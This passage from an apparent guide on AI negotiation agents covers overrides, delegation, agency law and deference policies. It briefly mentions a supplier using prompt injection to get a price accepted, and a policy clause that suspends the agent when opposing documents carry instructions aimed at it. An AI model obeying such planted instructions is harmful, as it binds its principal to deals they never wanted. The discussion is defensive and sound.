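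None of this shows that an AI agent would forecast better than a lawyer. The model that predicted civil cases correctly about 60% of the time was applied to different cases and a different question.

### What an accepted offer hides

A company learns what its claim was worth in court only if it refuses the offer and goes to trial. Similarly, a judge can find out whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime only by releasing that person. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as the *selective labels problem*, in which people's decisions determine whether anyone observes the true outcome.

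In the invented example below, an all-knowing observer can see what would have followed each alternative.

| Decision | Number | Worse than the alternative | Mistakes anyone can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer refused | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Offer accepted | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| Defendant released | 80 | 12 | 12 |
| Defendant detained | 20 | 14 | 0 |

Someone with only the visible results would conclude that refusing a settlement goes wrong 60% of the time and accepting one never does, although 40% of the acceptances were also mistakes. In the judges' decisions, they would see the 12 mistaken releases but none of the 14 unnecessary detentions. In both settings, the choice whose mistakes are hidden looks safer, which encourages companies to settle and judges to detain.

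The gap also distorts comparisons between operators and agents. An operator who overrides an agent only to accept offers will never have a visible failure, while one who overrides it to refuse them will have many, even if the second has better judgment.

Forecasts based only on decided cases can be wrong for the same reason. Plaintiffs won 19.5% of the malpractice cases in the California study. If defendants tend to settle the strongest claims, more than 19.5% of all claims would succeed at trial, and an agent that learned only from decided cases would accept too little for a strong claim. Kiser and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cases that settle, and most civil cases end before trial, by settlement or otherwise.

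### Judges who overrule a risk score

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, but they could observe crimes only by defendants whom judges had released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020.

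The algorithm used facts such as age and criminal record to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The law allowed judges to consider only those risks. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, or 18% of all its recommendations.

Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes because the court assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate how all defendants would have behaved if released. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have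 done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates disagreement about defendants' risk from disagreement about how many to release. At that rate, a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them will have the same misconduct rate, while a judge who ranks them less accurately will have a higher one.

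About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. Among the people judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

The standard errors are about six percentage points for the 90% and 14 for the 69%, so the second figure is much less certain. Without the random assignment, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

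The 10% of judges who did better overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar defendants. They did not differ from the others in experience, political party or whether they had a law degree, but they were less likely to be former police officers. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

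The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. An earlier version of the Kleinberg study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), likewise found that judges treated noise as useful information. An operator who starts accepting low offers just after losing an unrelated trial may be making the same mistake.

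Judges' performance relative to the algorithm persisted to some extent. If a judge's early cases suggested a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's, the rate in later cases was about 0.7 points above it on average. A record of past overrides can therefore help show who should keep the power to overrule an algorithm. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to assess most judges individually, and few operators will answer that many comparable offers.

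The 90% figure should not be applied directly to settlements. Bail judges had one measurable aim and usually decided from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes. An operator may know the case much better and may have to consider aims the agent was never given.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

People may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change that gave judges recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge might expect less criticism for a release the algorithm had recommended.

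Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. An operator who expects blame for a lost trial may likewise follow an agent's advice to settle more readily than its advice to refuse, so a high rate of deference does not show that the operator has good reason to trust the agent.

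### Retail managers who change orders and forecasts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts seller whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, though they helped for products in the growth stage and hurt for mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that the tool has little sales history for newer products, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more.

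A later experiment at a spare-parts chain produced the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm, and profitability was 4.92% higher than with automation alone. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage, so newer products probably do not explain the whole gain.

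The difference may come from where the merchants intervened. In the later experiment, they could correct a forecast and let the algorithm work out the consequences. This explanation is tentative because the experiments may differ in other ways. If it is right, operators have another reason to tell an agent about a lost witness and ask for a new estimate before overruling it.

The direction of an adjustment also matters. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies of people who adjusted a system's demand forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large. Sales forecasts differ from claim values, but plaintiffs' lawyers were also too optimistic. Both results suggest requiring better evidence from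 an operator who wants to raise an agent's estimate of a claim than from one who wants to lower it.

### Clients who trust a chatbot over their lawyer

Too much deference can also prevent a good settlement. Lawyers complained in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* that clients' use of AI was making cases harder to resolve. They said it gave clients unrealistic expectations, introduced wrong or irrelevant case law, and led clients to second-guess their lawyers more often.

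These complaints do not show how often AI advice prevents a settlement or how often the client is right. Lawyers also have an interest in clients trusting them. But the problem is plausible, because a client may give a chatbot a one-sided account of the dispute and leave out the other side's documents.

Suppose a chatbot estimates from the owner's account that the company's claim has a 70% chance of succeeding, which makes it worth 125,000. The company's lawyer has read the contractor's documents and puts the chance at 40%, which makes it worth 65,000. If the contractor offers 90,000 and the lawyer is right, refusing the offer because of the chatbot's estimate costs the company 25,000 on average.

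After checking that it is safe and lawful, the owner could give the chatbot the same documents the lawyer has and ask for a new estimate. If the chatbot and the lawyer still disagree, the owner needs to know how accurate each has been on similar claims. A chatbot without such a record does not deserve the deference that a tested litigation agent might.

The lawyer's estimate is worth checking too. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' results suggest that a client who thinks a very confident lawyer is too optimistic will often be right. A client who is even more optimistic than that lawyer probably has the worse estimate. When the lawyer is very pessimistic, the client has more reason to ask whether the claim is stronger than the lawyer thinks.

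## Authority to accept or refuse on someone's behalf

*Commitment authority* is the power to accept or refuse an offer in a way that binds the principal. In a legal settlement this power belongs to the client, so a client who trusts a chatbot over a lawyer can still refuse the offer. A company that uses an AI agent can keep this power, give it to the operator, or let the agent exercise it within limits. Economic theory helps compare these arrangements when the agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. The law determines which arrangements are possible and who pays when an agent accepts an offer it should have refused.

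### Letting the agent decide within limits

In the late 1970s, the economist Bengt Holmström studied the *delegation problem*, in which a principal cannot reward a better-informed agent for deciding well but can restrict the decisions it may make. He found that the principal should give the agent less freedom the more its aims differ from the principal's.

The earlier example of cheap talk shows how such a limit works. A claim is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 200,000. The agent knows the value and would like the company's minimum settlement to be 24,000 above it. Suppose the company now lets the agent set the minimum itself, up to 176,000. If the claim is worth 152,000 or less, the agent sets the minimum 24,000 too high. If it is worth more, the agent sets the minimum at 176,000, the average value of claims above 152,000. A higher cap would let the agent exaggerate on more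 claims, and a lower one would make the company settle its best claims for too little.

The table compares this arrangement with taking the agent's advice and with letting it decide freely. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the minimum and the claim's value. A company that ignored the agent and always set a minimum of 100,000 would have a typical error of 57,700.

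| Gap between the agent's ideal minimum and the company's | Best cap | Typical error with advice | Typical error with free choice | Typical error with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 192,000 | 23,000 | 8,000 | 7,800 |
| 24,000 | 176,000 | 37,500 | 24,000 | 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 57,700 | 50,000 | 40,800 |
| 80,000 | 120,000 | 57,700 | 80,000 | 54,700 |

Once the gap reaches 100,000, the best cap is also 100,000. The agent then always chooses the cap, so its knowledge doesn't help the company.

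In 2002, Wouter Dessein compared delegation with advice and found that in settings like this one, the principal (here, the company) does better to delegate whenever the agent's advice would convey any information. If the company expects the agent to inflate its figures, the agent can credibly report only a rough range, and the company loses more from that vagueness than it would from the agent's bias if it delegated.

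Delegation looks less attractive if the agent's advice is franker than the theory predicts, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues found it to be with language models. If the operator can correct the agent's figures for a known bias, advice is better than any form of delegation. The example also assumes that the agent knows exactly what the claim is worth and that the operator knows nothing useful. An operator who has heard that the main witness will not testify should not leave the decision to an agent that doesn't know this.

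For an agent that tends to settle, the useful limit is a minimum offer it may accept. A purchasing agent needs a maximum price, which some payment systems can enforce through machine-readable spending limits.

### Formal and real authority

In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

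A purchasing manager who has to review 200 supplier offers in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the manager can't check the AI agent's figures in that time, they will approve nearly all of its recommendations. The agent then has most of the real authority, even though the manager has formal authority. Similarly, FIDE's rules let a chess computer's operator answer a draw offer, but an operator who plays badly has little basis for disagreeing with the engine.

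In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into finding good options if they expect the boss to overrule them. This is a weaker reason to give formal authority to an AI agent than to a person, because the agent presumably analyses a claim just as thoroughly whether or not someone may overrule it. But an approval step adds little unless the operator has the time and information to judge the offer, and it can weaken the agent's bargaining position.

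### Bargaining with an agent that nobody can overrule

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by giving up their power to make concessions. One way is to send an agent with instructions that nobody can change, provided the other side knows they are fixed. Another is to use an agent with its own reasons to hold firm. His example was a motor insurer, which can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

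In the company's lawsuit, a trial is worth 65,000 to the company and would cost the contractor 95,000 on average. Suppose the agent announces that it will refuse anything below 90,000, and the contractor then makes a single final offer. If nobody can overrule the agent, the contractor pays 90,000, because that is less than a trial would cost it.

Now suppose the contractor knows that the operator can overrule the agent. The contractor offers 66,000 and the agent refuses. The operator accepts because a trial is worth only 65,000, so the company gets 24,000 less than it would have if the operator could not overrule the agent.

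The contractor doesn't need to be certain of an override. If *q* is the probability of one, an offer of 66,000 costs the contractor on average

66,000 × *q* + 95,000 × (1 − *q*) = 95,000 − 29,000 × *q*

This is less than 90,000 whenever *q* is above about 17%. If there is a 50% chance of an override, the agent can hold out for at most 80,500.

A commitment can also be a mistake, because the agent may be wrong about what the contractor will pay. Suppose the contractor has a document showing that the company's chance of winning is 30%, not 40%. The trial is then worth only 45,000 to the company, and the contractor will pay at most 75,000. It offers 66,000, the agent refuses, and nobody can overrule the agent. The company is left with a trial worth 21,000 less than the offer. Holding out gains 24,000 if the agent is right about the contractor and loses 21,000 if it is wrong, so the agent has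 to be right at least 47% of the time for the commitment to be worthwhile.

That figure makes commitment look better than it is, because it assumes that a company without a commitment gets almost the worst deal it would accept. If the two sides would otherwise split the difference, the company would get 80,000 in the first case and 70,000 in the second. Commitment then gains 10,000 or loses 25,000, so the agent has to be right 71% of the time for the company to break even. The Osaka bargaining experiment gives some reason for caution, since the offers GPT-5.4 refused were nearly always worth more to it than its own counteroffers.

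The contractor can use the same tactic. If its agent refuses to pay more than 70,000 and nobody can overrule it either, the case goes to trial and the two sides together spend 30,000 that a settlement would have saved.

A company's promise not to overrule its agent is hard to make believable, because the company can usually switch the agent off. United States law adds little assurance, since a principal can normally withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, although breaking that promise may make the principal liable for damages.

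### Actual and apparent authority

An agent's acceptance binds the principal if the agent had authority to give it. *Actual authority* comes from what the principal told the agent, and *apparent authority* from what the principal led the other side to believe. Suppose a company tells its purchasing manager to pay no more than 52 a case, but lets suppliers think that the manager can agree to any ordinary price. If the manager agrees to 55 with a supplier who doesn't know about the limit, the company has to pay 55. It may be able to recover the difference from the manager.

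A principal can therefore hand over the decision in advance, but a limit on the agent's authority gives little protection if the other side doesn't know about it. The principal is worse off when the agent is software, which is not a legal person and cannot owe the company anything. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz think courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor. They expect courts to ask whether the company or person who deployed it authorised its conduct. If the purchasing agent is software, the company may still have to pay 55, and its only possible claim is against the software's supplier, whose contract may rule out such a claim.

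An operator's power to override is most useful before the agent sends an acceptance. A refusal can be as final as an acceptance, because under ordinary contract law, refusing an offer or making a counteroffer ends the offer unless the other side has bound itself to keep it open.

### Settlement decisions by lawyers and insurers

Lawyers have less freedom than most agents to decide for the people they represent. Model Rule 1.2(a), as set out in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to "abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter." A lawyer therefore may not let an AI litigation agent accept an offer of 66,000 without the client's authority, even if the agent's estimate is right. The rule applies even when the client's decision is unwise.

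Whether clients can give up this decision in advance is less clear. The official comments on the model rules say that a client may authorise a lawyer beforehand to accept or reject an offer, and may revoke that authority at any time. A client could tell the lawyer to accept anything above 65,000, for example. *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, a Connecticut treatise, is stricter and says that clients ordinarily may not delegate the decisions reserved to them. The two views may be compatible if a client can approve a definite range of offers but cannot hand over the whole decision. Under either view, a client cannot use a lawyer to make the irrevocable commitment that Schelling described.

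US states differ on what happens when a lawyer settles without the client's permission. Many courts will not enforce the settlement, because hiring a lawyer does not by itself authorise the lawyer to settle. Georgia's courts enforce it unless the other side knew of a limit on the lawyer's authority. When they enforce it, the client is left with a claim against the lawyer. A client whose lawyer uses an AI agent should find out which approach the local courts take before the agent starts exchanging offers.

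Most liability insurance policies let the insurer settle a claim within the policy limit without asking the insured, so people who buy them give up that decision in advance. Policies for doctors and other professionals often include a *consent-to-settle clause*, which requires the insurer to get the insured's agreement. A settlement can harm a doctor even when the insurer pays all of it. US insurers have to report malpractice payments to a federal database that hospitals consult, so a doctor may have good reason to refuse an offer that the insurer would accept on financial grounds.

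Many of these policies also contain a *hammer clause*, which makes the insured pay some or all of the extra cost if they refuse a settlement. Suppose the insurer could settle for 300,000, the doctor refuses, and a jury awards 900,000. Under a strict clause, the insurer pays 300,000 and the doctor owes the other 600,000, plus the legal costs since the refusal. Under a milder clause that makes the insurer pay 70% of the excess, the doctor owes 180,000 of the award. In many states, an insurer that unreasonably rejects a settlement within the policy limit can itself owe the whole award, including the part above the limit.

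The doctor can still overrule the insurer's estimate but has a strong incentive not to do so on a hunch. A supplier that guaranteed its litigation agent's results could use a similar clause, ending the guarantee if the operator overruled the agent.

### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the Uniform Law Commission completed in 1999 and every US state except New York has enacted, sets rules for automated acceptance. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A company can therefore delegate the decision by putting a program into use, and the program's acceptance binds the company. In their commentary, the drafters treated the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the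 results, but they anticipated that later programs might act autonomously.

The Act gives people a limited right to cancel when they make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. Someone who types 100 cases instead of 10 may be able to undo the order if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. A company whose own program makes a mistake has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

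In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. The version that UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the Model Law attributes those actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, the guide suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits.

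Under the Model Law, a principal can also delegate decisions in advance. If a lawyer or other operator runs the system for a principal, ordinary agency law still determines whether the deal binds that principal.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, provides an escape from some unexpected deals. The other side cannot rely on the system's action if two conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
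- the other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

Suppose a purchasing agent accepts a price of 520 a case when every other supplier charges about 52. The company could probably get out of the contract, because the supplier should have seen that something had gone wrong. If the agent accepts 58 when it could have paid 51, the company has made a poor deal but probably not an unexpected one, so it has to pay.

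The guide adds that Article 8 can apply to errors caused by outside interference. A supplier that used prompt injection to get its price accepted could hardly deny knowing that the company did not expect the result. The company might still fail the first condition if it knew its agent was vulnerable and did nothing about it.

Countries may take years to enact the Model Law. In the meantime, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer terms that businesses could put in their own contracts. The European Law Institute had not approved this draft, dated 28 May 2026. Each side would accept the legal effects of its own system's actions and promise not to challenge a deal solely because no person supervised it. The draft has four options for unexpected outcomes:

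- Option A releases the party whose system produced the outcome.
- Option B lets that party object promptly, after which both sides review the action and may agree to set it aside.
- Option C lets the party choose between withdrawing and keeping the deal, with prompt notice of its choice.
- Option D lets the party withdraw by prompt notice, but binds it if it gives none.

Options C and D let a party wait and see how prices move. Suppose an agent unexpectedly agrees to 58 a case. The company keeps the deal if the market price rises to 62 the next day and withdraws if it falls to 50. A supplier should therefore insist on a short, fixed deadline for the notice.

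The supplier also needs to check how the contract defines an unexpected outcome. One definition in the draft covers any departure from the limits that the user set for the system in accordance with the contract. A company that had privately set a limit of 55 might use this definition to escape a deal at 58, even though the supplier could not have seen the limit. Another definition uses limits written into the contract itself, which both sides can read.

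### Responsibility for what an agent tells the other side

An agent can cost its principal money without accepting an offer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total, but the airline refused a refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

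Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

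*Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not establish that an AI agent's acceptance creates a contract. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate and Moffatt reasonably relied on it. The case was also a small claim, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts.

The same reasoning could still apply to bargaining. Suppose a purchasing agent carelessly tells a supplier that an order for 10,000 cases is certain, and the supplier buys cardboard for it. The company might owe damages even if it had allowed only a person to accept offers.

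### Disputes and proposals in 2026

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant cannot escape liability by blaming an AI system that it built, altered or used. Suppliers may share the responsibility. PYMNTS also reports that a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. A supplier and its customer can agree on who bears such losses, but their agreement does not bind consumers or regulators.

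A user's permission may not be enough to let an agent act. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. The agent logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request to browse and buy products. Amazon had not authorised this access, and the court held that the users' permission was not a substitute for Amazon's. By June the case was before a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, a platform could keep an agent out even when a buyer has authorised it to accept offers there.

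Contract law has for decades settled who has to honour a deal. The law is much less settled on how loyal and careful an AI agent has to be towards the person it represents. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a trade-press report on Project Deal, claims in its headline that the legal frameworks don't exist, which is too strong for the first question.

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms. According to a summary of the report in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), two people familiar with the talks said the company wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The talks covered haggling over goods, customer service disputes and salary negotiations. Anthropic declined to comment.

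One idea was for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it should follow. This would make the agent's actual authority clear and could settle later arguments about what the user had agreed to. It would not protect the user from a supplier who had never seen it and reasonably believed that the agent could accept.

Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Frequent checks give the user more control, but if the other side knows about them, they can weaken the agent's refusals, as the operator's power to override did in the lawsuit.

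Checks may still be worthwhile because agents often know little about what their users want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices traded books through Claude agents, each of which had learned its user's tastes in a five-minute chat. When the agents and their users separately ranked ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants, and less because of how they traded.

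Instructions about bargaining style mattered little in the same experiment. Colliander reports that agents told to be ruthless did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model from Haiku to Opus made six times as much difference. A signed brief would therefore probably help more by recording what the user wants than by telling the agent how hard to bargain. Anthropic's researchers also suggest that AI agents may need certification, like the licensing exams for human brokers, and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

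## How to write a deference policy and audit it

A *deference policy* is a rule, fixed in advance, for when the agent's assessment of an offer decides the answer, when a person decides, and on what grounds that person may override the agent. Kasparov's radius rule for draw offers was a very short deference policy. Fixing the rule in advance makes operators less likely to let the last result influence their answer to the next offer. It also lets an auditor compare what people did with what they had agreed to do.

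### What the policy has to settle

The policy should require the agent to report a continuation value, net of costs, because an operator who asks only for the chance of winning has to work out that value alone. The agent should also report the figures behind the value, so that an auditor can test its forecasts of wins separately from its forecasts of awards.

The policy then has to describe the cases on which someone has tested the agent's calibration, including the kind of claim and tribunal. In all other cases, a person should decide.

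An agent's authority should depend on the stakes. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, Adam Mills (2026) reports that banks and insurers often start an agent on a narrow set of simple cases and let it handle more as it proves accurate. Mills's source is Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for such decisions. Wehmeyer warns that a rising share of automated decisions can hide bad ones, such as loans the bank should have refused, so that share is a poor reason to give an agent more authority.

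The policy should accept four grounds for overriding the agent's assessment: facts the agent doesn't have, aims nobody gave it, harm to third parties, and the principal's attitude to risk. Given the experiments on adjusting forecasts, it can also let the operator make a small correction without giving a reason.

Offers expire, so the policy needs a deadline for the operator's decision and a default answer if the operator misses it. Without them, an operator who is away or undecided refuses the offer by accident. The policy also needs conditions for suspending deference, because the agent's past record can become a poor predictor of its judgment when the model, the opponents or the mix of cases changes.

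### A policy for settlement offers

Suppose a building supplier brings about 60 claims a year against contractors who have not paid. About 40 settle and 20 go to judgment. The claims manager runs an AI litigation agent, and the finance director can overrule both. The company has given its lawyer written authority to settle on these terms:

1. The agent states the chance of winning, the expected award, the remaining costs and the continuation value before it sees an offer, and again after reading it. The second continuation value is its assessment.
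2. Clauses 3 to 5 cover claims for unpaid goods that a judge will decide. The agent's vendor has a record of 180 forecasts on such claims, all made before judgment. The finance director answers offers on any other claim.
3. If the company is claiming up to 50,000, the agent answers the offer itself. Between 50,000 and 250,000, the manager answers and follows the agent's assessment unless clause 4 allows an override. Above 250,000, the finance director decides after reading the agent's estimate and the manager's.
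4. The manager may override the agent because of a fact that the agent doesn't have and cannot receive in time, an aim on a list that the finance director keeps, or a term that is unlawful or would harm people outside the dispute. The manager writes down the reason before replying. The manager may also move the agent's figure by up to 5% without giving a reason.
5. If the manager has not replied by noon on the day before the offer lapses, the agent's assessment decides. If the finance director has not replied by then, the company asks for more time and refuses the offer if it gets none.
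6. The manager decides all offers on claims up to 250,000 if the vendor changes the model or starts to earn more from one answer than from the other, or if a document from the other side contains instructions aimed at the agent. The same happens if, in any block of 40 judgments, the company wins at least six fewer claims than the agent's probabilities add up to. Only the finance director can restore the agent's authority.

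The bands in clause 3 use the amount claimed because the agent cannot change it. If they used the agent's own valuation, an agent that badly undervalued a large claim would also remove that claim from human review. The condition about the vendor's earnings guards against strategic miscalibration.

The first offer is 60,000 on a claim for 200,000, which the agent values at 65,000. The manager has read the same file and thinks the claim is worth 50,000, but has no new fact or listed aim. The 5% allowance could lower the agent's figure only to 61,750, which is still above the offer, so the company refuses it.

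The second offer is 40,000 for a claim of 130,000. The agent gives the claim a 50% chance of success with 12,000 in further costs, so the continuation value is 53,000. The manager has just learned that the main witness will not testify. The offer stays open for three days, so the manager has time to tell the agent, which lowers the chance to 35% and the value to 33,500. That is less than the offer, so the company accepts without an override. If the offer had been about to lapse, the manager could have overridden the agent under clause 4.

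The third offer is 150,000 for a claim of 325,000. With a 60% chance of winning and 15,000 in costs, the agent values the claim at 180,000. Because of the amount claimed, the decision goes to the finance director, who accepts the agent's figures but worries about losing because the company has only 250,000 in reserve. Under the logarithmic model of risk, the claim is worth about 146,000 to this company, so the director accepts the offer. A company with 1,000,000 in reserve would value the claim at about 169,000 and should refuse.

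### Rules that a machine learns from past cases

A company could fit the bands to past cases instead of writing them by hand. Computer scientists call this *learning to defer*. In their usage, the machine defers by handing a case to a person.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which answers cases, and a rejector, which decides whether to hand a case to a person. The training data include samples of the person's past decisions. The rejector's decision depends on whether the classifier or the person is more likely to be right, so the classifier may keep a case it finds hard if the person would do even worse.

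*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the standard cost function for numerical estimates, such as the value of a claim. If the agent uses its own estimate, the cost is its squared error. If it uses an expert's, the cost is the expert's squared error plus a consultation fee. Suppose the agent's typical error on a group of claims is 30,000 and the manager's is 20,000. With errors measured in thousands, the squared errors are 900 and 400, so consulting the manager is better if the fee is below 500 on the same scale. Squared error is not ideal for decisions about offers, though, because an error of 30,000 does no harm if the claim is worth 200,000 and the offer is 60,000.

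Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that attaches a confidence level to each answer and can pass the question to a human expert. The best rule is to pass it on when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

1 − (cost of passing it on) / (cost of a wrong answer)

If a wrong answer costs 10,000 and a review costs 1,500, the threshold is 85%. If the expert has a backlog and another case would cause delays costing 1,000, the threshold falls to 75%.

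These accuracies are unknown at first, and the system gets feedback on an answer only if the expert reviews it. A system that relied on its average so far could stop sending cases for review after a lucky run, and then no feedback would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate. With 1,000 questions planned, no backlog and an 85% threshold, it would need 55 correct answers in a row at one confidence level before it stopped sending questions at that level to the expert.

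Settlements fit these methods poorly. Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert always supplies the correct answer, but a claims manager can only add a second opinion. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its method needs past cases with known answers and assumes that conditions stay the same. It also warns that accountability can become unclear when a model and a person share a decision.

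The person's reliability may change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a method that uses an expert's recent results to anticipate changes caused by fatigue or bias. It adapted better than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. A company that makes thousands of small purchases could use such methods to set its bands, but the building supplier, with 20 judgments a year, should set its bands by hand.

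### Signed payment mandates

Software can enforce parts of a purchasing policy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. Under the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the final purchase directly, while one who will be absent signs an *open mandate* that sets limits. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, payment company Worldline's guide to an earlier version, gives the example of an instruction to buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers on their release if the price is under €250.

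When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents both documents. The merchant and the payment companies then check the limits with ordinary code rather than a language model. An open mandate should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not present another one until it has a receipt showing that the last attempt failed, which stops it from using one permission for several purchases. The signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute.

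A mandate works well for the parts of a policy that code can check, such as a price limit or an expiry date. It does not test whether a price within the limit is good. Developers can add new kinds of limit if they specify how code should evaluate them, but it is hard to write code that identifies a good reason for an override.

A price limit may also weaken the buyer's bargaining position. A merchant that has to check the limit must be able to see it, and could reject the purchase and quote a new price just below the limit. Putting the limit in the part of the mandate that the buyer's payment provider checks would probably avoid this.

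### What to write down

For each offer, the building supplier's log should contain these entries, in this order:

- the agent's estimate and the version of the model, before the agent sees the offer or anyone discusses it
- the manager's own estimate, before the manager sees the agent's
- the offer and the agent's revised estimate
- the answer, who gave it and the reason for any override
- the award and costs after a judgment, or the sum received after a settlement.

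A manager who has seen the agent's estimate of 65,000 will probably give a figure close to it, and an agent that reads the manager's doubts may lower its estimate to match. An estimate the manager gives after the judgment is even less reliable, since the lawyers surveyed about their own cases remembered their results too favourably.

With both estimates on file, the company can compare the manager's average squared error with the agent's across all judgments, including those on claims where the two agreed about the offer. If it studied only the overrides, it would have few cases to compare.

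Wehmeyer recommends tracking the override rate and looking for the types of case where people repeatedly correct the agent. The written reasons for overrides are more useful than the rate alone. If most overrides cite missing facts, the company should give the agent more information. If most cite the same aim, it should add that aim to the agent's instructions.

### How many results a test needs

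Suppose the agent keeps giving claims a 70% chance when only 60% of them succeed. The usual formula for the number of judgments needed to detect this is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 170

The 1.96 limits the chance of falsely flagging an accurate agent to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error if it exists. Smaller errors take much longer to detect.

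| True success rate of claims given 70% | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 680 |
| 60% | about 170 |
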